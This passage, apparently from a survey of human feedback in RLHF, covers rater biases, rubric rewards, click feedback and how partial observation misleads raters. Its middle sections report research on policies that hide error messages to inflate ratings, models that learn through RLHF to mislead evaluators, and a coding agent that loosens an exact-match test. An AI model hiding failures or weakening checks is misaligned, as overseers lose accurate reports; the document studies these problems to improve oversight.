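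Asking people for the weights is more direct, but their answers may not match how they judge. PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100 before they saw any responses. On average they gave helpfulness 90, factuality 89, safety 81 and reflecting their values 54. Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the participants' later ratings. People who gave a quality high priority favored responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Length, formatting and refusal language, which weren't in the survey, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as the text measures of the qualities that were.

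Some of this mismatch may come from crude text measures, since counting words can't show whether an answer is well judged. But participants' specific requests were more informative. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A team that wants to know how much people value brevity should probably ask about it directly, instead of asking them to rank it among abstract virtues.

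A third option is to learn the weights from overall preferences. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) trained separate scorers for six components of role-playing, such as empathy and conversational sense, and used a small neural network to combine them. Accuracy at predicting people's overall choices rose from 56% to 68%. The learned combination reflects raters' overall preferences, including their biases, so if raters overvalue length, it will too.

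### The halo effect

Component ratings help only if raters judge the components separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a 1977 definition of the halo effect as "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". A rater who likes a response may score it as more accurate, clearer and safer than it is, and the component scores then all record the same overall opinion.

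As a first indication, the table shows how strongly each component correlates with overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023). A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Component | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

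A high correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings doesn't prove a halo effect, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the rise in the first row. Stronger models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses, so almost all of them were coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.6 out of 4, and correctness still distinguished good responses from bad ones.

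However, 0.94 is suspiciously high. If two separate groups of three raters both scored helpfulness, their average scores would correlate at about 0.92, by a rough calculation from the dataset's agreement statistics. Correctness and helpfulness, which the same people scored, correlate slightly more strongly, so those people probably made related errors on the two scales. A halo would have this effect, but so would a rater mistaking a false statement for a true one and raising both scores. The low figures for complexity and verbosity don't rule out a halo, because those scales don't measure how good a response is.

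Responses that are good in one way and bad in another provide a better test. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, built such a test for AI judges, with human scores as the reference. They split texts into those whose score on the target component was close to their other scores and those where it was far from them, while keeping the target scores balanced. They then measured how well the judge matched the human scores in each group. A judge that ignores the other components should do about equally well in both. When three AI models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, the models' correlation with human scores was 0.12 to 0.22 lower in the second group. A method that broke each summary into small claims and checked each one reduced the gap to 0.05 or 0.06, which was not statistically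 significant.

A team could run the same test on human raters, with expert scores as the reference. The test would need responses that are good in some respects and bad in others, such as well-written answers with a wrong number, because a halo effect is hardest to detect when a response is uniformly good or bad.

The order of the questions may also affect raters' answers. PRISM's participants scored components only after choosing a favorite response, so some of those scores may be justifications for that choice. Quan tested the opposite order, randomly splitting 200 pairs of creative texts into two groups. For the first group, three raters directly compared the texts in each pair. For the second, they first scored how well each text followed the user's intent, then its expressiveness, readability, richness and logic, and then gave an overall preference. Raters agreed more on each component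 than on direct overall comparisons, and scoring the components first also raised agreement on the overall preference.

That is evidence of better reliability. The five questions may have helped raters notice more, or they may just have given everyone the same definition of good writing. None of the five is about originality, so raters who would have rewarded it may have stopped. To tell these explanations apart, a team would need an outside measure, such as which texts readers choose to finish.

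### Rubric checklists

A rubric divides quality into narrower items that a judge can mark as passed or failed. In recent AI training, an AI model usually does the marking, and human judgment enters mostly through the list of items. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models use a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question. One version of their reward is the total weight of the items a response passes, divided by the total weight of all items. They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

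Here is how a rubric for the mole question might score the two responses:

| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to see a doctor (essential) | 1.0 | Pass | Fail |
| Lists warning signs (important) | 0.7 | Fail | Pass |
| Has a friendly tone (optional) | 0.3 | Fail | Pass |
| Avoids giving a diagnosis (pitfall) | 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

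B fails the essential item but recovers the lost points by passing two less important ones. Any weighted sum allows this, including a sum of component ratings. If a team thinks friendliness should never compensate for missing safety advice, it needs a separate rule, such as capping the score at 0.3 for any response that fails an essential item.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the AI judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, and they found the fixed weights hard to tune. But a single score doesn't show how the judge weighed the items, and it makes the halo effect possible again.

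On 1,000 medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, a model trained with this second version scored 35.9%. The score was 23.9% when the judge rated responses without a rubric and 31.7% when it compared them with a reference answer. The score fell to 32.0% when AI models wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the expertise behind the rubrics. In a separate comparison, using one generic rubric for every prompt also did worse than tailoring rubrics to each prompt.

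HealthBench itself grades responses with physician-written rubrics, so these results could partly reflect the match between training and test that Bansal and colleagues found. This match isn't the whole explanation, because training with science rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training without rubrics.

Rubrics have since spread to other kinds of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their use for tasks with no answer key and for models that work with images. Rubrics can also help when there is an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one team got better results by combining automatic checks on closed problems with rubrics on open-ended ones than by using either alone. It also describes a team that used rubrics to penalize faulty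 reasoning in math solutions that reached the right answer.

With a rubric, validity depends mostly on the person who wrote it rather than on the rater. The mole rubric, for example, has no item for asking how long the user has had the mole, so a policy trained on it would not be rewarded for asking, however useful a doctor would find the question.

### Two readings of the same choice

Even the simplest label, "I prefer this one", can have two meanings when raters watch something unfold over time. Knox and colleagues studied this with short clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. One rater might judge the reward that the van collected during the clip, which the researchers call partial return. Another might judge how good its decisions were. The measure for the second reading is regret, the amount by which the van's moves reduced the best total it could have achieved:

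regret = best total available at the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total still available at the end)

Suppose the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Two clips begin with the van ten moves from the destination, so the highest total it can get is 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin on each. In clip B, it makes three moves straight toward the destination and finds no coins.

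| | Clip A: toward the coins | Clip B: toward the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | 3 − 3 = 0 | −3 |
| Moves left to the destination | 13 | 7 |
| Best total still available | 50 − 13 = 37 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (0 + 37) = 3 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Two raters who agree about what everything is worth will usually give opposite labels here if one judges collected reward and the other judges decisions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater chooses A, which has 3 points more reward, about 95% of the time. The second chooses B, which has 3 points less regret, equally often.

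To find out whether people judge clips by regret or by collected reward, Knox and colleagues taught 50 crowd workers the rules of a similar game and collected 1,812 preferences between clips. Regret clearly predicted the choices better. On a typical choice, the regret model gave a probability of about 57% to the option the person picked, compared with 54% for the collected-reward model and 50% for guessing. Much of the behavior still fits neither model, perhaps because people often couldn't work out the best route.

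Most training methods nevertheless assume that raters judge collected reward. If a rater picks clip B for its good decisions, such a method infers that the three moves toward the destination earned more reward than the three coins. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the method ends up learning how good each move is compared with the best move available. If it learns this perfectly, the mistake is harmless, because the best moves still get the highest scores. If the estimate is imperfect, a route that loops back to its starting point can appear to earn reward, and a policy could then collect reward by driving in circles. The researchers found a way to reduce this error, and concluded that with this fix the wrong assumption often does little damage.

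A team can also bring raters' choices closer to what its preference model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed some people each clip's collected reward and others its regret, without telling them to use the number. Each group's choices moved toward the measure it was shown. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked. When the trained raters judged a different game, those who had learned to use collected reward kept doing so, but those who had learned to use regret didn't, possibly because the harder calculation had tired them. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

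The distinction between good results and good decisions mostly disappears when raters judge a single chatbot response, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, but it matters for long tasks. If one AI agent guesses at the cause of a software bug and happens to fix it, while another tests each possibility carefully and runs out of time, a rater asked "Which is better?" could reasonably choose either. A policy trained on choices that favor the lucky fix may learn to guess.

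### Users who click and users who don't

Companies can collect labels from users at almost no cost by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Lambert notes that some training methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, can learn directly from these labels on single responses, without pairs. Like a rater's choice, a thumbs up is ambiguous, since it could mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant, or just "thanks". Users also decide whether to leave a label at all.

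This can mislead, as an example with invented click rates shows. A company gives a plain version of a chatbot to 1,000 users and a flattering version to another 1,000.

| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900 | 800 |
| Satisfied users who click thumbs up | 1%, or 9 | 5%, or 40 |
| Dissatisfied users | 100 | 200 |
| Dissatisfied users who click thumbs down | 20%, or 20 | 20%, or 40 |
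| Share of clicks that are positive | 31% | 50% |

The plain version satisfies more people, but the flattering version gets better feedback because the people who like it are more likely to click. Flattery is a realistic worry. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Unequal click rates don't always reverse a ranking. The odds that a click is positive equal the true odds of satisfaction multiplied by the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate. For the plain version, that is 9 × (1% / 20%) = 0.45, or 9 thumbs up for every 20 thumbs down. If the ratio were the same for both versions, clicks would understate satisfaction with each, but the plain version would still rank higher. The ranking can reverse when a change to the chatbot affects who clicks as well as who is satisfied.

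The company can't tell from the clicks alone whether this has happened, because it doesn't know how many satisfied users stayed silent. It can find out by asking a random sample of users about a response they have just received and following up with those who don't answer. If the survey shows that 1% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users click, each satisfied click should count as 100 people and each dissatisfied click as five. For the plain version, weighting the 9 satisfied and 20 dissatisfied clicks this way recovers the original 900 satisfied and 100 dissatisfied users.

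## Choosing what raters get to see

A random survey can correct for which users choose to give feedback, but the users who answer may still be wrong about what the AI did. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to book a refundable hotel room, and the agent might book a nonrefundable one and reply "Done." The user then gives a thumbs up because they believe the room is refundable.

Raters often judge an observation, such as a final answer, a log or a short clip, and have to infer the behavior behind it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters believed it was holding it and gave positive feedback.

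### From behavior to belief to label

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model how such a label comes about. Take an agent that installs software:

1. The trajectory is everything that happened. For example, the agent ran the installer, the installation failed, and the agent discarded the error message.
2. The observation is the part that the rater sees, here an empty log.
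3. The belief is the probability the rater gives to each trajectory that could have produced this log, such as 90% that the installation worked and 10% that it failed.
4. The choice is the label. The rater compares two observations by their expected return, which is the value of each possible trajectory, averaged using the probabilities in the rater's belief.

If G(s) is the true value, or return, of trajectory s, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to s after seeing observation o, the expected return is

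V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all trajectories s

and the rater chooses o₁ over o₂ with probability σ(β(V(o₁) − V(o₂))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with beliefs added, and a higher β means a more consistent rater.

Standard RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of the trajectory itself, without modeling what the rater believes happened. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model therefore learns how good a trajectory looks to raters. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would be right on average even if they saw nothing, because they would already know how often it failed. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

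### Hidden failures and padded logs

Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. One policy succeeds 60% of the time and logs its errors, so raters can tell which attempts failed. Another succeeds 55% of the time and discards its error messages, so its log is always empty. Raters take an empty log to mean a 90% chance of success.

| | Logs errors | Hides errors |
|---|---|---|
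| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average rating | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average overestimate | 0 | 45% × 0.9 = 0.405 |
| Average underestimate | 0 | 55% × 0.1 = 0.055 |

Raters overrate each hidden failure by 0.9 and underrate each success by 0.1, so the worse policy's average rating is 0.35 above its true value. If the two approaches start out equally likely and the average ratings serve as rewards, the ideal policy at a penalty strength of λ = 0.2 hides errors 4.5 times as often as it logs them. With accurate ratings, it would log errors 1.3 times as often as it hid them.

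Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it when raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the truly best policy, and it also looks better to them overall. Nobody has to intend the deception, because hiding errors earns more reward. The raters' 90% may have been accurate at first, if the early policy rarely hid errors. Once training rewards hiding them, an empty log becomes weaker evidence of success.

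Raters could respond by distrusting empty logs. In this example, the honest policy gets the higher average rating if they take an empty log to mean less than a 60% chance of success. But many programs print nothing when they work. A better agent might succeed 90% of the time, log its errors when it fails and print nothing when it succeeds. Raters who take an empty log to mean a 50% chance of success would give it an average of only 0.45. If the agent instead prints a thousand-line report on every run, the report shows raters whether the installation worked, but it wastes the user's time, which lowers the value of each run by 0.2. The agent is then worth 0.70 instead of 0.90, yet its average rating rises from 0.45 to 0.70, so training favors printing the report.

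In overjustification, a policy gives up real performance to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work when 15 minutes would do, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They also prove that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, provided that a given trajectory always produces the same observation and the truly best policy doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that raters follow the choice formula above, which real people do only roughly.

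### What stays unknown when beliefs are known

If a team knew what raters believed, it could attribute their feedback to the behavior they thought they saw. In the robot experiment, positive feedback would then train the reward model to give high reward for holding the ball rather than for being in front of it.

Raters' choices can't always reveal what they value if they see only part of what the agent did. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages beforehand. Raters who see the log think the two cases are equally likely, and their choices show that they value the log at 5 on some scale. Installations with error messages on and off could then be worth 5 and 5, 8 and 2, or 0 and 10, respectively. All three pairs average 5, so they predict the same labels, but training on the last would teach the agent to switch off error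 messages. Raters would have to see the agent's commands for their labels to show which pair is correct.

More generally, Lang and colleagues show that one can't tell from the labels whether the true return is G or G + G′ + c. Here c is any constant, and G′ is any change in return that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under raters' beliefs for every possible observation. Adding c doesn't affect which policy is best, but adding G′ can. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity.

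In the paper's version of the padded-log example, the only possible G′ is zero, so knowing raters' beliefs is enough to recover the true return up to a constant. In four tests with simulated raters, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for raters' beliefs found it in three of them, but one of those successes was luck because the labels were not enough to determine the answer.

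People don't form probabilities over every event in a long log, so a team couldn't write down such beliefs. Lang and Forré instead describe a belief as a short list of features, such as how firmly the rater thinks the hand is holding the ball. The ambiguity disappears if raters' beliefs across all observations are varied enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. This result is still theoretical, and showing raters better evidence is usually more practical than modeling their mistakes.

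### When raters see everything and still get it wrong

Lang and Forré distinguish a lack of access from a lack of competence. A rater may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

Training can make this problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to check each AI answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to check each AI-written program. Each task had 250 questions. After the question-answering model was trained on a reward learned from human judgments, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. These evaluators had to decide which of two options was right, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. For programs, the training reward imitated the simple tests that evaluators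 tended to run, and the error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The models were small and the time limits short, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems.

Experts still disagree when they have more time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average to complete, and each comparison took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect taste, since they also considered style and layout.

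Disagreement between raters can also hide the difference a team wants to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of AI analyses of lung cancer data. Their scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the average difference between the two types of agent was only 0.39. The sample was small, but with so much disagreement the scores are weak evidence of which type was better.

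A rater may also misjudge what will happen after the part they see. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that experimenters changed people's preferences by changing their beliefs about an agent's abilities. For example, someone who thinks a robot never slips might prefer a shortcut along a cliff edge, and training on that preference could send a clumsy robot over it. Users may also wrongly predict how an AI's advice will turn out, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for their feedback after a simulation of the consequences.

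### More time

Extra time lets a rater look for evidence, but a rater who already knows the AI's answer may mostly find reasons to believe it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw which of two answers GPT-4 had chosen and its argument for that choice. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then had about 20 minutes for online research.

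The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. It helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than GPT-4's 75%. Ten other people who did the research without seeing an AI answer got 73% right. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen an AI answer.

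Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps, but the result suggests an easy precaution. When a question has a checkable answer, raters can write down their own before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that making people decide first can reduce their reliance on AI advice. The team should also keep the time limit fixed, because changing it midway may change the ratings.

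### Tools and source files

Raters who can open the underlying material can check some things they would otherwise have to guess. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyze microscope images, an expert reviewed 20 runs against checklists with 1,273 items in total. The expert skipped 15% of the items, while an AI judge that saw only a selection of the files left 20% undecided. The expert could decide 63% of those, apparently by opening files the judge had not seen.

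A "can't tell" option also shows a team which evidence is missing. If many raters choose it for the question "Did the agent use the right data?", the team probably needs to give them the data files.

Tools may lead raters to concentrate on whatever is easy to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, three studies in which people reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. Participants often checked arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to give arithmetic a lot of weight and the choice of sources very little.

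### Process logs

A log can contain evidence of a failure that isn't visible in the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something earlier in the log contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. A careful reader of the full log would have had a chance to catch most of these failures.

But people often miss such evidence. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a technology company asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. Many found the logs long and repetitive.

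The researchers then tried shorter displays with 12 participants. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong results when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the two displays were used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the process looked reasonable. This is a new source of bias, because a policy trained on their labels could earn reward for reaching a wrong answer through steps that look sensible.

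A third study, with 12 new participants, tested a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, which the researchers didn't consider a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The new display put a green check mark beside any requirement listed as complete in the agent's log, even if the log was wrong, and the researchers suspect that these marks added to the false confidence.

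The source of the log therefore matters. One participant in the first study read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. If the policy writes its own account, training can shape that account as easily as the answer. A record from the browser or operating system is harder to shape, although the policy can still hide an important step among thousands of harmless ones.

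Software can help by picking out the decisions that a person should check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that replaces an exact-match test with one that accepts similar answers, which changes what the final score means. The researchers' method groups related evidence and links each group to the original files. In their tests, it helped most of the eight AI monitors find such decisions and the evidence for them. They also tried it on five real research tasks, but they haven't shown that it makes human raters more accurate.

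### AI-written critiques and verdicts

Another option is to have an AI point out possible errors. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an early success in which people who saw AI critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters may always defer to an AI that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

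Deference also makes raters' errors correlated. If five raters work independently and each is wrong 30% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 16% of the time. If all five follow the same AI critique, they are wrong whenever it is, and the team pays five raters for one AI judgment. If the AI critic is related to the model in training, the two may also share blind spots.

How much raters defer depends on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on raters who checked facts in AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences where the AI was unsure and was right only 60.5% of the time. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results and quotations from sources but no AI opinion. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

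Showing raters the quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was correct, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

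*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance. On questions where an AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers, with an explanation of each, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. This mostly helped people accept good answers rather than catch bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

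Another method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the parts that the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. The smaller questions may have covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

Showing raters arguments for both sides may make them defer less to the AI. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned an AI about problems with two possible answers, and half first read its arguments for each answer. Those who had read both arguments did better when the AI's own answer was wrong, though not significantly better overall. The debate format tested by Jain and colleagues also avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help when the AI was right, and raters may have ignored the debate.

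Some deference to an AI assistant is worth accepting when it is much more accurate than the raters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant did better than unaided people on every legal requirement they had to check. People working with it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. That works well for a court that wants fewer errors overall, but it's riskier in RLHF, because training can push a model toward the few kinds of error that the assistant and its users both miss.

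Before collecting labels in bulk, a team can measure the risk that a wrong AI critique will mislead raters. It can give raters items with known answers, including some the critic gets wrong, and compare their accuracy with and without the critique. It should report accuracy separately for items the critic gets right and items it gets wrong, since an overall average can hide a large drop in accuracy on the second group.

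The team also needs to repeat the test as raters gain experience. In a later round of the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the hard sentences, the quotations no longer helped measurably, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than when they worked unaided.

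## Testing whether presentation sways raters

Raters who have all the evidence they need can still respond to how an answer looks and sounds. A response may gain votes because it appears on the left, is long, uses bold headings, sounds confident or agrees with the user. Researchers have three main ways to measure these effects.

### Swaps, edits and regressions

In an order swap, some raters see response A first and others see the same pair with B first. If each rater's order is random, any difference between the two groups' results that is larger than chance would produce comes from the order.

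In an edit experiment, a researcher changes one feature of a response and leaves the rest alone. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji did this with deliberately flawed answers and found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

When testing whether presentation sways raters, it is hard to change only one feature of a response. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which studies biases in reward models, includes instructions for having an AI make a response vaguer and then make it precise again at about the same length. Because the AI has rewritten both versions, its writing style is less likely to explain why raters prefer one of them. But the vague version also contains less information, so raters who prefer the precise one aren't showing a bias.

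A regression uses choices raters have already made. The researcher measures how the two responses in each pair differ and fits a formula that predicts the winner from those differences. This can cover many features and huge numbers of votes, but it only shows which features are correlated with winning. If good responses tend to be long, the regression will attribute some of the effect of unmeasured quality to length.

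### Order

Suppose raters choose response A 64% of the time when it appears first and 56% of the time when it appears second. The log odds are 0.58 and 0.24. If appearing first adds the same amount, b, to either response's score, then:

- A first: quality gap + b = 0.58
- A second: quality gap − b = 0.24

The quality gap is the average of the two log-odds, 0.41, which corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. The order effect b is half their difference, 0.17. A team that always showed A first would measure a quality gap of 0.58, about 40% too large.

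Small order effects take many labels to detect. With 100 labels in each order, the 95% margin of error on b is about 0.28, so an effect of 0.17 could easily be due to chance. The team would need roughly 300 labels in each order to distinguish it from zero.

Showing each pair in a random order is simpler, and here it gives almost the right answer, since the average of 64% and 56% is 60%. It works less well if the order effect is very large. With b = 2, A would win 92% of the time when shown first and 17% when shown second. The average is 54%, so A would still rank first, but its measured lead would shrink from 0.41 to 0.17.

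Recent studies of people have found small average order effects or none. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, with three people for each pair. The text was blurry until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what each person read. Raters showed no preference for the first or second response (p = 0.59). With nearly 3,000 choices, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in the worked example, where the first response wins 54% of the time overall. However, the blurred text may have made people read more carefully than usual, so this result might not carry over to ordinary interfaces.

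Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare responses from two anonymous AI models. Response A won 49.94% of the time, so there was no sign that position affected votes. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found a small position effect when 530 returning PRISM participants talked with four models side by side. Participants ranked the model in the last position best 28.6% of the time, and the model in each of the other positions best 23% to 24% of the time.

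Position can sway AI judges much more than human raters. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the same participants and hold its own conversations, it ranked the response in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best only 7.2% of the time.

An average order effect near zero can also hide individual effects that cancel out. If half the raters favor the option on the left and half favor the one on the right, neither side wins more often overall, but many individual choices would change after a swap. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that AI judges kept their verdicts after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons, and warns that a low average order bias doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. To check this in people, a team has to show the same rater both orders, far enough apart in time that the rater doesn't simply repeat a remembered answer.

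### How raters read a pair

The mouse recordings also show that in 54% of trials, raters went back to a part they had already left. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among raters who reread anything, 74% finished on the response they chose, which suggests a final check before clicking.

Raters who reread were more likely to agree with one another, while those who read slowly or went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree. A team could use these signs to find uncertain labels, but it shouldn't delete those labels automatically. Careful raters can also go back and forth when two responses are close in quality, so deleting the labels would leave mostly easy pairs.

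Raters also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially of responses they rejected. De Langis and colleagues didn't find that raters who read less disagreed more. But if most raters skip the last paragraph, they can agree with one another while missing the same error there. A long response can also look thorough to someone who hasn't finished it.

### Length

In the PRISM ratings, length mattered more than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured. They compared responses to the same prompt, accounting for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. Ratings were 5.56 points higher out of 100 for each standard deviation increase in length, and 1.93 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings. Later in the conversations, when participants rated two responses from the same model, the difference for length was only 1.84 points.

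Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied its odds of being the favorite by 1.57. That is an increase of 0.45 in log odds, slightly more than the quality gap in the order-swap example. But these responses were short, averaging about 306 characters for the ordinary model, so another 100 characters could add a lot of substance.

Raters may prefer longer answers because they are better. If someone asks "is this mole bad?", an answer that describes warning signs and says when to see a doctor is longer and more useful than one that only says when to see a doctor. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. That fits the idea that some questions need fuller answers, though raters could also be more easily impressed by length in those cases.

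An edit experiment can separate the effect of useful detail on ratings from the effect of length. For example, a team could write three answers to the same question: a short one, a padded one that repeats the same points in more words, and a detailed one as long as the padded one.

| Comparison | Longer answer wins | Lead in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against short | 55% | 0.20 |
| Detailed against short | 65% | 0.62 |

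If the effects are additive, length alone accounts for 0.20 of the detailed answer's lead, and the added information accounts for the other 0.42. The team can check this by asking raters to compare the detailed answer with the padded one. Raters should prefer the detailed answer about 60% of the time.

If raters prefer the padded answer, that is good evidence of a length bias. They may still have the bias if they reject it, because they may like long answers in general but dislike this one for repeating itself. The team can also cut the repetition from a long answer and ask an expert to confirm that nothing useful is gone.

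### Formatting

Formatting is easier to edit, because a researcher can remove bold text and headings without changing a word. But its effects are hard to separate by regression, since answers with bold text also tend to have headings, lists and more words. The table shows Zilinskas and colleagues' estimates of how the odds of winning on Compar:IA changed with each standard deviation increase in a feature, as they controlled for more of the other features.

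| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

In the last column, which uses a slightly smaller set of votes, the figure for lists is no longer statistically significant. A researcher who tested only lists would have credited them with an effect that comes mostly from the features that appear with them. The 11% increase in the odds for bold text would raise a 50% win rate to 52.6%. A more varied vocabulary went with a larger increase in the odds, 16.8%, although voters can notice it only by reading.

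Bold text mattered less when people voted after several exchanges. They may have had more time to look past the layout, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may already differ from other users.

Whether a preference for formatting is a mistake depends on what the ratings should measure, so even a clean edit experiment doesn't settle the question. For example, numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow but no more accurate.

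### Confident wording

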